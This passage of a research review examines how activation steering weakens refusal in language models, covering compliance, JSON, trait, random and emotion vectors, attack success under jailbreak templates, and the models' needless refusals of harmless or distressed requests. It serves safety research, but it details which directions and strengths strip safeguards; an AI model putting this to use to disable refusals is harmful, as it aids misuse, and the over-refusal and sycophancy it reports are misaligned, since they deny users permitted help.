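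Other researchers have used the same observation for defence. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes one method that safeguards only the first two tokens of an answer and another that safeguards the first five. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), however, traces shallow alignment to the same tendency of models to stay consistent with what they have written, and argues that this tendency also creates weaknesses later in an answer, even after a model has begun to refuse.

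### The token-by-token evidence

To test their explanation, Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models one token at a time. They took 125 harmful answers to HarmBench requests, which another model (Mistral-7B-Instruct) had written, and fed them to both versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. At each position they recorded the probabilities that the two versions gave to every possible next token, and measured how far apart these were with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

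D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the two versions' probabilities for token x, and the sum covers all tokens. D is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

With both kinds of steering and both models, the divergence was largest at the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, and then fell quickly to a steady level. This would be expected if steering mostly changes how an answer begins.

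The steered and unsteered models' predictions would probably converge even if steering were equally strong at every token, so the convergence is weaker evidence than it looks. Both models are given the same prewritten harmful answer and predict each next token. Before the first token, the unsteered model predicts a refusal. Twenty tokens into the answer, a refusal is no longer the obvious continuation for either model, and the preceding text makes the next word fairly predictable.

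KL divergence also measures only the size of a change. A spike at the first token could mean that the model switched from refusing to complying, or from one way of refusing to another. Xiong and colleagues address this ambiguity with a few sample answers, in which the steered models begin with an agreeable phrase or a JSON structure where the original models had refused. Adding up the probability of all common refusal openings, with and without steering, would have been more convincing.

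Steering only some of the tokens would test the mechanism directly. If the harm comes from the opening of the response, steering only the first few tokens should cause nearly all of it, and steering only the later tokens should cause very little. Xiong and colleagues report neither experiment, and Aravindan and colleagues repeat the first-token explanation without testing it.

It may also apply less well to newer models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request in writing before deciding whether to answer. Safety training changed that model's predictions mostly during the assessment and around the decision, not at the first few tokens. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it does not refuse at its first token. Compliance steering still made it more vulnerable to CoP, but the cause is unknown because the KL analysis covered only Llama-3-8B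 and Gemma-7B. Steering might have changed the reasoning or the opening of the final answer.

### Do harmful prompts come to look harmless?

Xiong and colleagues also propose that steering changes how the model represents the request itself. In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy at every layer. They then plotted the activations from layer 30 in two dimensions and drew a straight line between the harmful and harmless prompts. With compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of the line, and with JSON steering, 58.2% did.

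These percentages don't measure the share of harmful prompts that the model mistook for harmless ones. The plots use t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours in the original space close together on the page but doesn't preserve larger distances, and can stretch one region and squeeze another. A straight line on the page therefore corresponds to no particular boundary in the model's thousands of dimensions. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the picture is qualitative and the line only illustrative.

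The percentages also fit the model's behavior poorly. Almost the same share of prompts crossed the line under both kinds of steering, but the attack success rate on direct requests was 38.5% with compliance steering and 20% with JSON steering. If crossing the line made the model answer, the two rates should have been much closer.

Another problem is that the plots compare harmful prompts after steering with harmless prompts before steering, but a deployed vector acts on both. When a developer adds the same vector to every activation at a layer, all the points move together and the gaps between them stay the same. Later layers can change those gaps, but the plots don't show whether they do. Xiong and colleagues write that harmful and harmless prompts become inseparable, but showing this would require a plot or a classifier with both groups steered.

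A uniform shift could still cause harm if the model's threshold for refusing stays the same, as in the refusal-margin example. The model might then still distinguish the two kinds of request well but refuse fewer of both.

Layer 30 is also very late, since Llama-3-8B has only 32 layers. As with Goyal and Daumé's plots, the movement may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give more than any change in how it understood the request. If so, the plot shows the first-token effect again and is not separate evidence for the explanation.

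Xiong and colleagues had a better tool, a linear classifier that works in the full space, but they don't report how far either vector shifts its score. Measuring that shift at the last token of the user's request, in the layers just after the steering, would show whether JSON steering makes the model represent a harmful request as more harmless or only changes how the answer starts.

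## Why directions unrelated to safety can weaken refusal

Steering towards JSON output made Llama-3-8B answer more harmful requests, although nothing in the JSON examples concerned harm. One possible explanation is that the vector points partly away from refusal and so lowers every request's score, as in the refusal-margin example. Another possibility is that refusal depends on activations staying near their usual values, so a strong push in any direction can disturb it.

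If a steering vector weakens refusal because it overlaps with the refusal direction, a developer can measure the overlap in advance and perhaps remove it. If refusal is fragile in general, the developer can't tell whether a vector is safe without testing it.

### Trait vectors and the refusal direction

The main evidence for overlap comes from *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, by researchers at the Technical University of Munich. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for nine traits: sycophancy, hallucination, openness, corrigibility, self-awareness, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, coordination with other AIs, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They computed each vector as a difference of means over multiple-choice questions, each with one answer showing the trait and one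 showing its opposite. They applied each vector at a single layer, with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.

Steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 points on plain JailbreakBench requests, but steering some traits raised it by more than 30 points under two simple jailbreak templates. The largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

Whether a vector raised or lowered attack success often had little to do with what the trait means. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it, as one might expect of traits that make a model more agreeable. But the self-awareness vector also raised it, while the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it.

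The researchers then compared each vector with a refusal direction. This too was a difference of means, between harmful and harmless prompts, from the layer where it best controlled refusal without much distorting the answers to harmless prompts. For each trait vector they calculated its cosine with the refusal direction and the average change in attack success per unit of steering coefficient:

s = [A(1.5) − A(−1.5)] / 3

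Here A(α) is the attack success rate at coefficient α. If overlap explains the side effect, s should be positive for vectors that point away from refusal (a negative cosine) and negative for vectors that point towards it.

That is mostly what they found. On plain requests, the correlation between the cosine and s ranged from −0.78 to −0.96 across all six models. It was just as strong under the templates, except that the smallest Qwen model showed no relationship under one of them. Each correlation uses only nine vectors, but chance would rarely produce so many strong correlations with the same sign.

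Reversing the sign of a vector also roughly reversed its effect. This is good evidence for overlap, because steering that merely disrupted refusal should weaken it whichever sign the vector had. The vectors affected responses to harmless requests in the same way. On the Qwen models, the anti-LGBTQ vector sharply increased needless refusals, while the self-awareness vector reduced them.

The Munich researchers also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Under one template, a 0.1 lower cosine was associated with an extra 4 points of attack success per unit of coefficient on Llama-2-7B and an extra 19 on Qwen2.5-32B. But on plain requests, the figure for the four Qwen models stayed between 2 and 3 points, with no clear trend. The comparison is also doubtful because the larger models may have had longer vectors.

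### Removing the overlap

Correlation alone can't show that the overlap causes the harm. The researchers therefore subtracted from each trait vector v the part that lay along the refusal direction r, which has length one:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

The new vector has a cosine of zero with r, so if the overlap were the only cause, steering with v′ should leave attack success unchanged. The next table gives the average absolute change in attack success, in points, over all nine traits and all coefficients. Each cell shows the average before and after the subtraction.

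| Model | Plain requests | One template | Other template | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 → 3.5 | 5.6 → 4.7 | 4.3 → 3.8 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 → 3.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 8.2 → 6.2 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 → 2.5 | 20.6 → 17.4 | 15.6 → 12.6 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 → 1.8 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 17.9 → 14.5 | 19% |

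Removing the overlap helped on every model, but at least three quarters of the side effect remained. An invented example shows how the cosine could predict the harm well but account for little of it. Suppose one vector raises attack success by 5 points, 1 through the measured refusal direction and 4 through other directions that also affect refusal. A second vector has twice the overlap and raises attack success by 10 points, 2 through the measured direction and 8 through the others. The cosine predicts the harm perfectly, but removing the overlap eliminates only a fifth of it.

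The Munich researchers suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed only one, or that later layers may turn what is left of the vector back into something that affects refusal. Their published abstract refers to overlap with a refusal "subspace", meaning a set of directions, which fits the results better than a single direction would.

Part of what remained may also be noise. The table averages absolute changes, so increases and decreases don't cancel, and any small disturbance that alters a few answers out of 100 adds to the average. Testing random vectors of the same length would have measured this noise, but the study did not include that test.

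### Random directions and harmless features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random vectors could make models answer harmful requests. They added a random vector at one layer to the activations of every token except the special ones that mark the structure of a chat. They set the vector's length as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer, so that steering strengths were comparable between models.

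Korznikov and colleagues tested models that gave no harmful answers to JailbreakBench requests before steering. Steering them in random directions raised the rate of harmful answers to 1–13%, depending on the model and the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overall rate was 4.6% across 1,000 random directions at 0.75 times the average activation length. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 3.8% at 0.5 times the average length. At these strengths the models kept most of their general ability, and Llama's MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point.

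The 13% is Llama's rate for requests about fraud and deception. The rate was 0.1% for both sexual content and economic harm. So any random push may weaken refusal a little, but the requests most at risk are probably those the model was already close to answering.

They also steered Llama with 1,000 SAE features. On a single request about bomb-making, features produced harmful answers 1–4 percentage points more often than random directions at the same layer and strength. Over the whole benchmark, the rate was 4.6% for both, though one caption gives a range of 4.5–5.6% for Llama. In that comparison, they applied the features at layer 19 and the random directions at the middle layer. Later layers were generally less vulnerable, so features may have a somewhat larger effect despite the equal rates.

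Of the 1,000 features, 817 made Llama answer at least one harmful request. The paper's text gives 353 as the number of features that worked on at least five requests, but a caption gives 668. The lower number is more plausible because 387 of the random directions worked on at least five requests, with the same average rate. The most harmful feature, which represents modal verbs such as "might", worked on 35 requests. Another of the more harmful features represents brand identity. When Korznikov and colleagues strengthened this feature through Goodfire's hosted service at the default settings, Llama said that it wouldn't write a scam email and then wrote one.

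Anyone who can steer a model could exploit such effects deliberately.

Overlap with a single refusal direction doesn't explain these results well. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with a refusal direction, and the cosines averaged 0.027. The modal-verb feature had a cosine of only 0.005. For random directions, the expected overlap follows from the number of dimensions. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a typical size of 1/√d. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. A push of 0.75 times the average activation length therefore moves the activation along the refusal direction by only

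0.75 × 0.016 ≈ 0.012

times that length, or about 1%. That could tip a request already on the edge, but hardly one with a comfortable margin.

The harmful features also generalised poorly. A feature that made Llama answer a request in one category was often hardly more likely than the average feature to work on a request in another. If each feature worked by lowering a refusal score shared by all requests, the same features should have worked on most of the easy requests.

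The word "fragility" may still overstate the finding. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each request had only one answer without steering, while the 1,000 random directions gave the model 1,000 chances to answer differently. An unsteered model that chose its tokens with some randomness, as chatbots commonly do, might also have given an occasional harmful answer. Sampling 1,000 unsteered answers to each request would show how much of the 4.6% is due to steering.

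Errors by the automated judge are a smaller concern. Human readers agreed with its label on 94 of 100 answers it had classed as harmful, and it counted incoherent text as safe.

### Why random directions did little in the emotion study

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered along directions for valence and arousal, and used nine random directions as controls. The refusal rate stayed within 2–3% of its unsteered level with all nine. This seems to contradict the finding that directions unrelated to safety can weaken refusal, especially as both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B.

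| | Korznikov and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 1,000 | 9 |
| Size of the push | 0.75 times average activation length | Up to 0.45 in absolute units |
| Where applied | One middle layer | Every layer |
| Requests | JailbreakBench | HarmBench and two sets of mostly harmless prompts |
| Before steering | 0% harmful answers | 86.5% refusals on HarmBench |
| What the judge counted | Harmful answers | Refusals |
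| Result with random directions | 4.6% harmful answers | Refusals within 2–3% of baseline |

The 13% in the summary of *The Rogue Scalpel* applies to the most vulnerable category. The overall figure for this model is 4.6%, so the two studies differ by only about two points. With nine directions and a different set of requests, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Some of the difference may come from how often each model refused before steering. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the unsteered model refused or answered safely every time, so steering could only make the result worse. Llama already failed to refuse 13.5% of the HarmBench requests before steering. Steering it in a random direction could make it answer some requests it had refused and refuse some it had answered, and these changes would partly cancel in the total. Counting each kind of change separately would show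 whether this happened.

The difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. Nearly every harmful answer is also a failure to refuse, so counting refusals should show at least as large a change. A judge that counts refusals could miss some harmful answers by classifying an opening disclaimer as a refusal, but this would have to happen often to explain the gap.

The size of the push is the most likely cause, though the published strengths can't be compared directly. A push of 0.45 at a single layer would match 0.75 times the average activation length only if that length were 0.6. But Sun and colleagues steered every layer, and the pushes add up in the residual stream. By the sixteenth layer, sixteen pushes in the same direction would add up to

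16 × 0.45 = 7.2

If each layer had its own unrelated random direction, the total length would be only about √16 × 0.45, or 1.8. Judging whether either total is large would require the activation lengths.

Sun and colleagues took three of their nine random control directions from the plane that valence and arousal define. Each of the three is a mixture of valence and arousal, and steering along either one changed refusal, so it would be surprising if the effects canceled out in all three mixtures. Yet the controls' results were flat. The control directions may have differed from layer to layer, so that steering at one layer worked against steering at another. If so, the controls were much weaker than the emotion steering, and their results are little evidence of whether refusal is fragile.

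Layer choice is a less promising explanation, because Sun and colleagues also steered the early and middle layers, which Korznikov and colleagues found were the most vulnerable.

Researchers could settle the matter by adding the same random vectors to Llama-3.1-8B at several fractions of its activation length, testing the model on both sets of requests, and having both judges score every answer.

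Overlap with the refusal direction does not easily explain the emotion results on its own. The refusal direction is almost at right angles to the emotion plane, with cosines of only −0.058 for valence and −0.021 for arousal. Raising arousal with a coefficient of 0.30 therefore moves the activation away from refusal by about 0.006. Pushing directly against the refusal direction with the same coefficient moves it by 0.30, almost fifty times as far. Yet the arousal push lowered the HarmBench refusal rate by 27 points, about a third of the 84.5-point drop from the direct push.

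The arousal vector must therefore affect refusal mainly in some other way. Sun and colleagues argue that it changes the probabilities of the words that open a refusal, and Xiong and colleagues suggest something similar for JSON steering.

### Which parts of the network carry the effect

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering aimed at refusal itself, shows how a vector can influence refusal without being close to the usual refusal direction. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced how vectors work in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They treated each model as a network of connected components and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the next token. When they restored the unsteered activations everywhere except in the most important connections, about 10% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

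The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the activation at each token separately. An attention head calculates scores that determine which earlier tokens it reads from, then copies values from those tokens. Cheng and colleagues blocked the vector's influence on each part in turn and measured how much this reduced the vector's ability to cause or prevent refusals.

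| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.8% |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2% |

The losses don't add up to 100% because the routes interact. For example, changing the values at one layer alters the input to later MLPs.

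The small loss in the first row means that the steered model attends to mostly the same words as before. Refusal steering works mainly by changing the information that the attention heads copy and the MLPs process, so a steered model may attend to the dangerous part of a request and answer anyway.

Cheng and colleagues also worked out what each head does to a steering vector. A head multiplies its input by fixed weights, so they applied those weights to the vector alone and checked which output words the result favoured. On Gemma, one vector had no recognisable meaning by this test, but after a head had transformed it, the top words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety".

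This gives some support to the Munich researchers' suggestion that later layers can recreate a refusal signal after it is removed from the vector. A developer who inspects a vector only at the layer where it enters the model could miss how later heads process it.

### Is one refusal direction enough?

Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of making a refusal vector on Gemma and Llama: taking a difference of means, training the vector to make desired answers more probable, and training it to favour desired answers over undesired ones. All three vectors controlled refusal well, but the cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. Two random directions in Llama 3.2 3B's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the vectors were related but far from identical.

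The vectors nevertheless affected the model through nearly the same connections. The important connections for any two vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and those found with one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. A random set of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

A single direction is enough to control refusal, but it doesn't capture everything that affects refusal. Another vector can have a cosine of only 0.10 with the difference-of-means direction and still control refusal about as well, so a low cosine doesn't mean that a vector is safe to steer with.

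The vectors may be more similar than their cosines indicate. Cheng and colleagues set most of each vector's entries to zero, keeping those that contributed most to refusal. The vectors still worked with about 85% of their entries removed on Gemma and about 96% on Llama. The remaining entries overlapped more than expected by chance. Comparing a trait vector with a refusal vector on just these entries might predict side effects better than an ordinary cosine, which gives the unimportant entries the same weight.

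Removing entries at random also did little damage until about 40% were gone. The refusal signal is therefore spread over many dimensions, with some redundancy. This may be why it is hard to remove from a trait vector by subtracting one direction.

These findings favour a broader version of the overlap explanation, in which a vector weakens refusal when it enters the pathway that produces refusals, whatever its direction. This could explain why the trait vectors kept most of their effect after one direction was removed, and why arousal affected refusal even though its cosine with refusal was close to zero. But Cheng and colleagues studied only vectors made to control refusal, at one layer per model, and did not trace a sycophancy vector, a JSON vector or a random one.

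General fragility is still needed to explain why random directions weaken refusal, since there is no reason to expect them to favour the refusal pathway. It may also account for much of the trait vectors' effect on plain requests, where they changed attack success by an average of 1.5 to 4.2 points, about as much as random directions did in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. The steering strengths and models differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes an average shift of a few points poor evidence that a trait is specially connected to refusal.

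The large shifts under jailbreak templates are harder to attribute to fragility, since they followed the cosine closely and changed sign with the vector. But none of these studies combined random directions with templates. If random vectors also raised attack success by 20 or 30 points under templates, the case for overlap would be much weaker. If they added only a few points, a developer would have good reason to treat the larger shifts as specific to the vector used, and to look for another that produces the same behaviour with less harm.

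## Emotion directions, refusal and jailbreaks

Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards higher arousal made it refuse fewer harmful requests, although the arousal direction barely overlaps with the refusal direction. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) had already reported in *Representation Engineering* that adding a happiness vector made a chat model comply with every harmful request they tried.

### Happiness and compliance

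GPT-4 wrote more than 1,200 short scenarios that each evoke one of six emotions without naming it, such as coming across a street musician who plays your favourite song perfectly. Zou and colleagues made a vector for each emotion from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's activations on these scenarios, then gave the model 500 harmful instructions. It complied with none of them when unsteered or steered with the sadness vector, and with all of them when steered with the happiness vector.

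They compare this to people, who tend to be more compliant in a good mood. The result supports the comparison less than it seems to, because compliance was already zero and the sadness vector couldn't have lowered it. They also report no control with a random vector of the same length.

The 100% figure also doesn't measure how many answers were dangerous. In one published excerpt, the model with added happiness opens with delight at being asked, then mostly exclaims about how amazing the feeling is. With added sadness, it apologises and begs the user not to leave, without refusing or answering the request. Zou and colleagues don't report whether the compliant answers were accurate or usable.

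### Finding the valence and arousal axes

Sun and colleagues replaced separate emotions with two continuous dimensions, pleasantness and activation. Anger, for example, is unpleasant and highly activated, while relief is pleasant and neither activated nor calm.

The researchers started from a public collection of 211,225 texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They made a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average activation for neutral texts from the activations for that emotion's texts. They then had the model rate each emotion word from −1 to 1 for valence and arousal. Llama rated joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60. The valence and arousal axes are the perpendicular directions along which the emotion vectors best match these ratings.

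The match is close, with correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to these same ratings. In a harder test on 44,728 English words that people had rated, the best correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues argue that arousal depends on context, which single words lack.

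As a second check on the axis labels, another model scored the steered text on a five-point scale. Steering along the valence axis moved the valence score by about 0.75 in either direction. Steering along the arousal axis raised the arousal score by 0.50 but lowered it by only 0.16. "Arousal" is therefore a less accurate label than "valence", particularly at the calm end, and the arousal axis has the more consistent effect on refusal.

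### How far refusal fell

The table shows Llama's refusal rate on HarmBench at different arousal coefficients. The last column shows the probability that the answer starts with a word typical of refusals.

| Arousal coefficient | Refusal rate | Probability of a refusal opening |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| −0.10 | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| 0 | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| +0.10 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 65.4% |
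| +0.45 | about 5% | – |

The last row doesn't measure usable harmful answers. Garbled text doesn't count as a refusal, so a model that has broken down can score close to zero for refusal. At a strength of 0.45, between 29% and 71% of outputs under arousal steering were out of distribution, meaning that they no longer resembled the model's normal output.

The drop in the refusal rate to 59.5% is more informative. The share of requests the model did not refuse tripled, from 13.5% to 40.5%. But this isn't an attack success rate because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a steered answer can be safe without containing a refusal phrase.

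Sun and colleagues also tested whether arousal steering damaged other abilities. At a coefficient of 0.20, Llama's accuracy on a set of competition math problems fell from 39.2% to 37.8%, and its instruction-following score fell from 62.7% to 60.9%. Both losses are small, and fewer than 2% of outputs were out of distribution at coefficients up to 0.20. However, refusals fell by only four points at 0.10, and the large drop appears at 0.30, which is beyond the range of the published ability tests.

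Qwen3-14B showed a weaker effect, but the evidence for it is cleaner. At a coefficient of 3.0, its refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 67.0% with only 0.5% of outputs out of distribution, so garbled text can't explain the drop. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate also fell from 89.5% to 67.0%, but 17% of its outputs were out of distribution. The Qwen models needed coefficients about seven times as large as Llama's, which may only mean that their activation vectors have larger norms. Sun and colleagues ran the math and instruction tests only on Llama.

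### Less flattery, more refusal

A developer might lower arousal to make a model less sycophantic. Sun and colleagues measured sycophancy as how often the model agreed with a view the user stated before asking a multiple-choice opinion question. Steering with a coefficient of −0.30 reduced agreement from 78% to 61% on politics questions, from 97% to 84% on a survey about language research, and from 69% to 65% on philosophy questions.

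The same steering made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Turning arousal up instead made the model refuse less and agree more, with agreement on the political questions rising to 84%. A developer could therefore use this axis to reduce either flattery or needless refusals, but would make the other worse.

Steering valence involves a harsher version of the same trade-off. At −0.30, it cut agreement on the political questions from 78% to 47%, the largest reduction in the study, but raised refusals on XSTest, which Sun and colleagues used as a set of safe requests, from 8% to 55%. The 47% may also exaggerate the gain, because if each question offered two answers, a model choosing at random would agree with the user half the time. On the language-research survey, steering valence in either direction reduced agreement, which looks more like disruption than more independent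 judgment. However, steering along random directions had little effect on agreement, so disruption probably doesn't fully explain the reduction.

*The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar result in two larger models, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards positive emotions made both more sycophantic. Based on its own experiments, the post rejects the explanation that positive emotion is simply entangled with a drive to win approval.

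### Joy and excitement raised refusal

Adding the excitement vector made Llama refuse more, although excitement is very pleasant and very activated and its position on those two axes would predict less refusal. Valence and arousal therefore don't capture everything about emotion that affects refusal.

At a coefficient of 0.30, the excitement vector raised the HarmBench refusal rate from 86.5% to 93.8%. Joy raised it to 95.5%, anger to 97.5% and sadness to 98.5%. The fear and disgust vectors also raised it. Sun and colleagues attribute the size of these changes to each emotion vector's mix of valence and arousal, but that doesn't explain why joy and excitement increase refusal.

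The way Sun and colleagues built the axes may explain this. Each emotion vector is the difference between emotional and neutral text, so all of them probably share a component that represents emotion in general. Before fitting the axes, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average of the emotion vectors, which removes the shared component from the axes but leaves it in the individual vectors. If that component makes refusal more likely, every emotion vector could raise refusals, whether the emotion is positive or negative. Steering with the average vector alone would test this.

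Joy encouraged refusal in the newer Llama, so the 2023 finding that happiness encourages compliance doesn't simply carry over to that model. The two studies used different models and built their vectors differently, and it isn't clear which difference led to the opposite results.

An unrelated group, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), did find that lower arousal is safer. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, they steered Qwen3-8B through SAE features for valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). On a scale from −10 to 10, setting arousal to −3 reduced the rate of unsafe outputs on HarmBench by 21.7% relative to neutral, and setting valence to −3 reduced it by 52.7%. High dominance reduced it by 68.3%, partly because the model gave generic replies saying it couldn't answer.

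Their measure of unsafe output combines harmful, biased and hallucinated answers, so it isn't comparable with a refusal rate. They tested random features only on a logic task, where those features had much less effect than the emotion features. The best arousal setting for solving problems was +3, on the opposite side of neutral from the setting that reduced unsafe output, so a developer who tuned arousal for accuracy would move away from the safer setting.

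### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues call their explanation lexical mediation. Words that typically open refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", are unpleasant and calm in the model's emotional space, while words that open helpful answers, such as "Here" and "Yes", are more pleasant. Steering towards higher arousal makes the refusal words less likely and the helpful words more likely, and the rest of the answer follows from the opening, as in Xiong and colleagues' account of JSON steering.

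Llama's openings are certainly distinctive. Across the benchmarks, 83.4% of its refusals began with "I", compared with 4.6% of its compliant answers. Sun and colleagues followed the balance between the two groups with the log-odds

L = log [P(refusal openings) / P(compliance openings)]

At an arousal coefficient of +0.30, L fell by 5.63. With natural logarithms, this means the ratio inside the brackets shrank by a factor of about 280. Yet a refusal word was still the most likely opening for 68% of the requests, down from 91%, so the original preference for refusing must have been very strong on many of them.

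The probability of a refusal opening stays within about six percentage points of the refusal rate throughout the table above. Lexical mediation predicts this, but so does almost any other explanation. If steering changed the model's decision by some other route, the opening word would still change with the decision, because Llama's refusals have a distinctive opening.

#### Freezing the words

In a more direct experiment, Sun and colleagues recorded the scores that the model gave to 21 typical opening words at the start of each answer, then held the scores at those values for the rest of the answer. This alone, without any steering, reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%. Doing the same to 21 random words had no effect.

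This is weak evidence that refusal depends on those words, because the random words are a poor control. On most harmful requests the model scores "I" very highly as a first word, and the freeze keeps that score high at every later position, where "I" usually doesn't belong. A random word generally starts with a low score, so freezing it changes nothing. Some of the answers counted as lost refusals may therefore have been incoherent text, and Sun and colleagues don't report how coherent the answers were. Freezing equally common words unrelated to refusal would be a better control.

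They also write that the steering effect collapses when the words are frozen, but in their results it was larger. Lowering arousal to −0.10 raised refusals from 86.5% to 90.0% (3.5 points) without freezing, and from 26.0% to 44.0% (18 points) with the words frozen. The second change may be larger because refusals started lower and had more room to rise. Steering may also have altered the scores before they were frozen, which would fit lexical mediation. In either case, the experiment doesn't show that blocking these words blocks the effect of steering.

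#### Where the words lie

The model computes a score for each word by comparing the final activation with a fixed vector for that word. Sun and colleagues measured these vectors along the emotion axes. Refusal words averaged −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, while compliance words averaged +0.012 for valence and roughly zero for arousal.

On these figures, the groups differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, so steering valence should have the stronger direct effect on the choice between them. But steering arousal controlled refusal more consistently. The averages imply an angle of about 197° between the groups, whereas the published angle is 256°, which would put most of the difference on the arousal axis. The two angles can't both be right, and the explanation depends on which one is correct.

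The differences are also very small. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and a push of 0.30 at every layer in exactly the same direction would total 9.6. Multiplying by the difference in arousal gives

9.6 × 0.007 ≈ 0.07

The measured change in log-odds was 5.63, about eighty times as large. The model rescales its activations before scoring words, so the two numbers aren't in the same units, but the gap suggests that steering works mostly indirectly, through its effect on later layers. Individual neurons didn't account for much of the effect either. When Sun and colleagues disabled the 500 neurons that most favour refusal words, refusals fell by about 5%, compared with no more than 0.5% for random neurons.

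Sun and colleagues present lexical mediation as one plausible pathway and say that steering may also affect planning or attention. This is consistent with *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), which reports that even sets of five directions fail to capture all of refusal in general contexts on Llama-3.1-8B. As with JSON steering, applying the vector only after a fixed, neutral opening would show how much of the effect depends on the first words.

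### Distress in an ordinary request

Users also express emotion, and the main documented result is that models become less helpful to people who sound upset. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a calm and a distressed version of each of 512 requests, half harmless and half harmful, by adding a short statement of feeling at the start without changing the request itself. Human and automated raters scored the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale.

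| Model | Refusal of harmless requests, calm | Refusal of harmless requests, distressed | Rise in first-word log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.19% | 21.35% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.25% | 22.91% | 3.23 |

The tests used 128 harmless requests, so the rise is roughly five requests on Llama, which could be chance, and 21 on Qwen, which is much less likely to be chance. Refusal rates also understate the problem, because some replies offered sympathy without answering the question. With those replies included, Llama failed to answer 30 of the 128 distressed requests and Qwen failed to answer 18.

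Miao and colleagues define distress as unpleasant and activated. If arousal worked in a prompt as it does in steering, the activated part should have reduced refusals. The unpleasant part may have outweighed it, or the model's arousal axis may not match what people mean by arousal. Results from Sun and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. They put alarming statements, such as news of a house fire, before requests. All 15 statements moved the model towards lower arousal and lower valence, and the one that moved it furthest increased refusals by 30%.

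The refusals may also be a response to what a statement of distress implies about the user, rather than an effect of emotion directions. Some of the requests were sensitive. For example, Qwen wrote a calm-sounding user a story about a character who uses heroin, but refused an anxious user and suggested a health professional. Raters agreed that the added statements didn't make harmless requests harmful, but the model may still have been responding to a possible risk to the user. Repeating the test with distress attributed to someone else would help separate the effect of tone from that of concern for the user.

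#### Steering against the shift

As a remedy, Miao and colleagues measured the average change that distress causes in 32 refusal-related SAE features, and subtracted it just before the model started to answer. Subtracting the change without scaling it lowered refusals of distressed harmless requests slightly, by 2.6 points on Llama and 4.9 on Qwen. A random direction of the same length lowered them by 1.8 points on both models. On Llama, the random direction also raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to 7.7%, which is further evidence that refusal can be fragile.

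They then amplified the subtraction twentyfold on Llama and tenfold on Qwen, and refusals fell to 7.29% on both. Llama still complied with none of the harmful requests, and its MMLU score rose slightly. Qwen's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.52% to 2.08%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. Of Qwen's 61 empathetic answers, 18 became plainly factual. The harmful requests were undisguised, but in Goyal and Daumé's experiments, steering against over-refusal did most of its damage under jailbreaks. The loss of safety could therefore be larger than these figures show.

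### Who could misuse these effects

Emotion steering adds little to the risks of releasing open weights, because people who run a model on their own computers have other ways to reduce its refusals. They can push directly against the refusal direction, which lowered Llama's refusals about three times as much as raising arousal did, or they can retrain the model.

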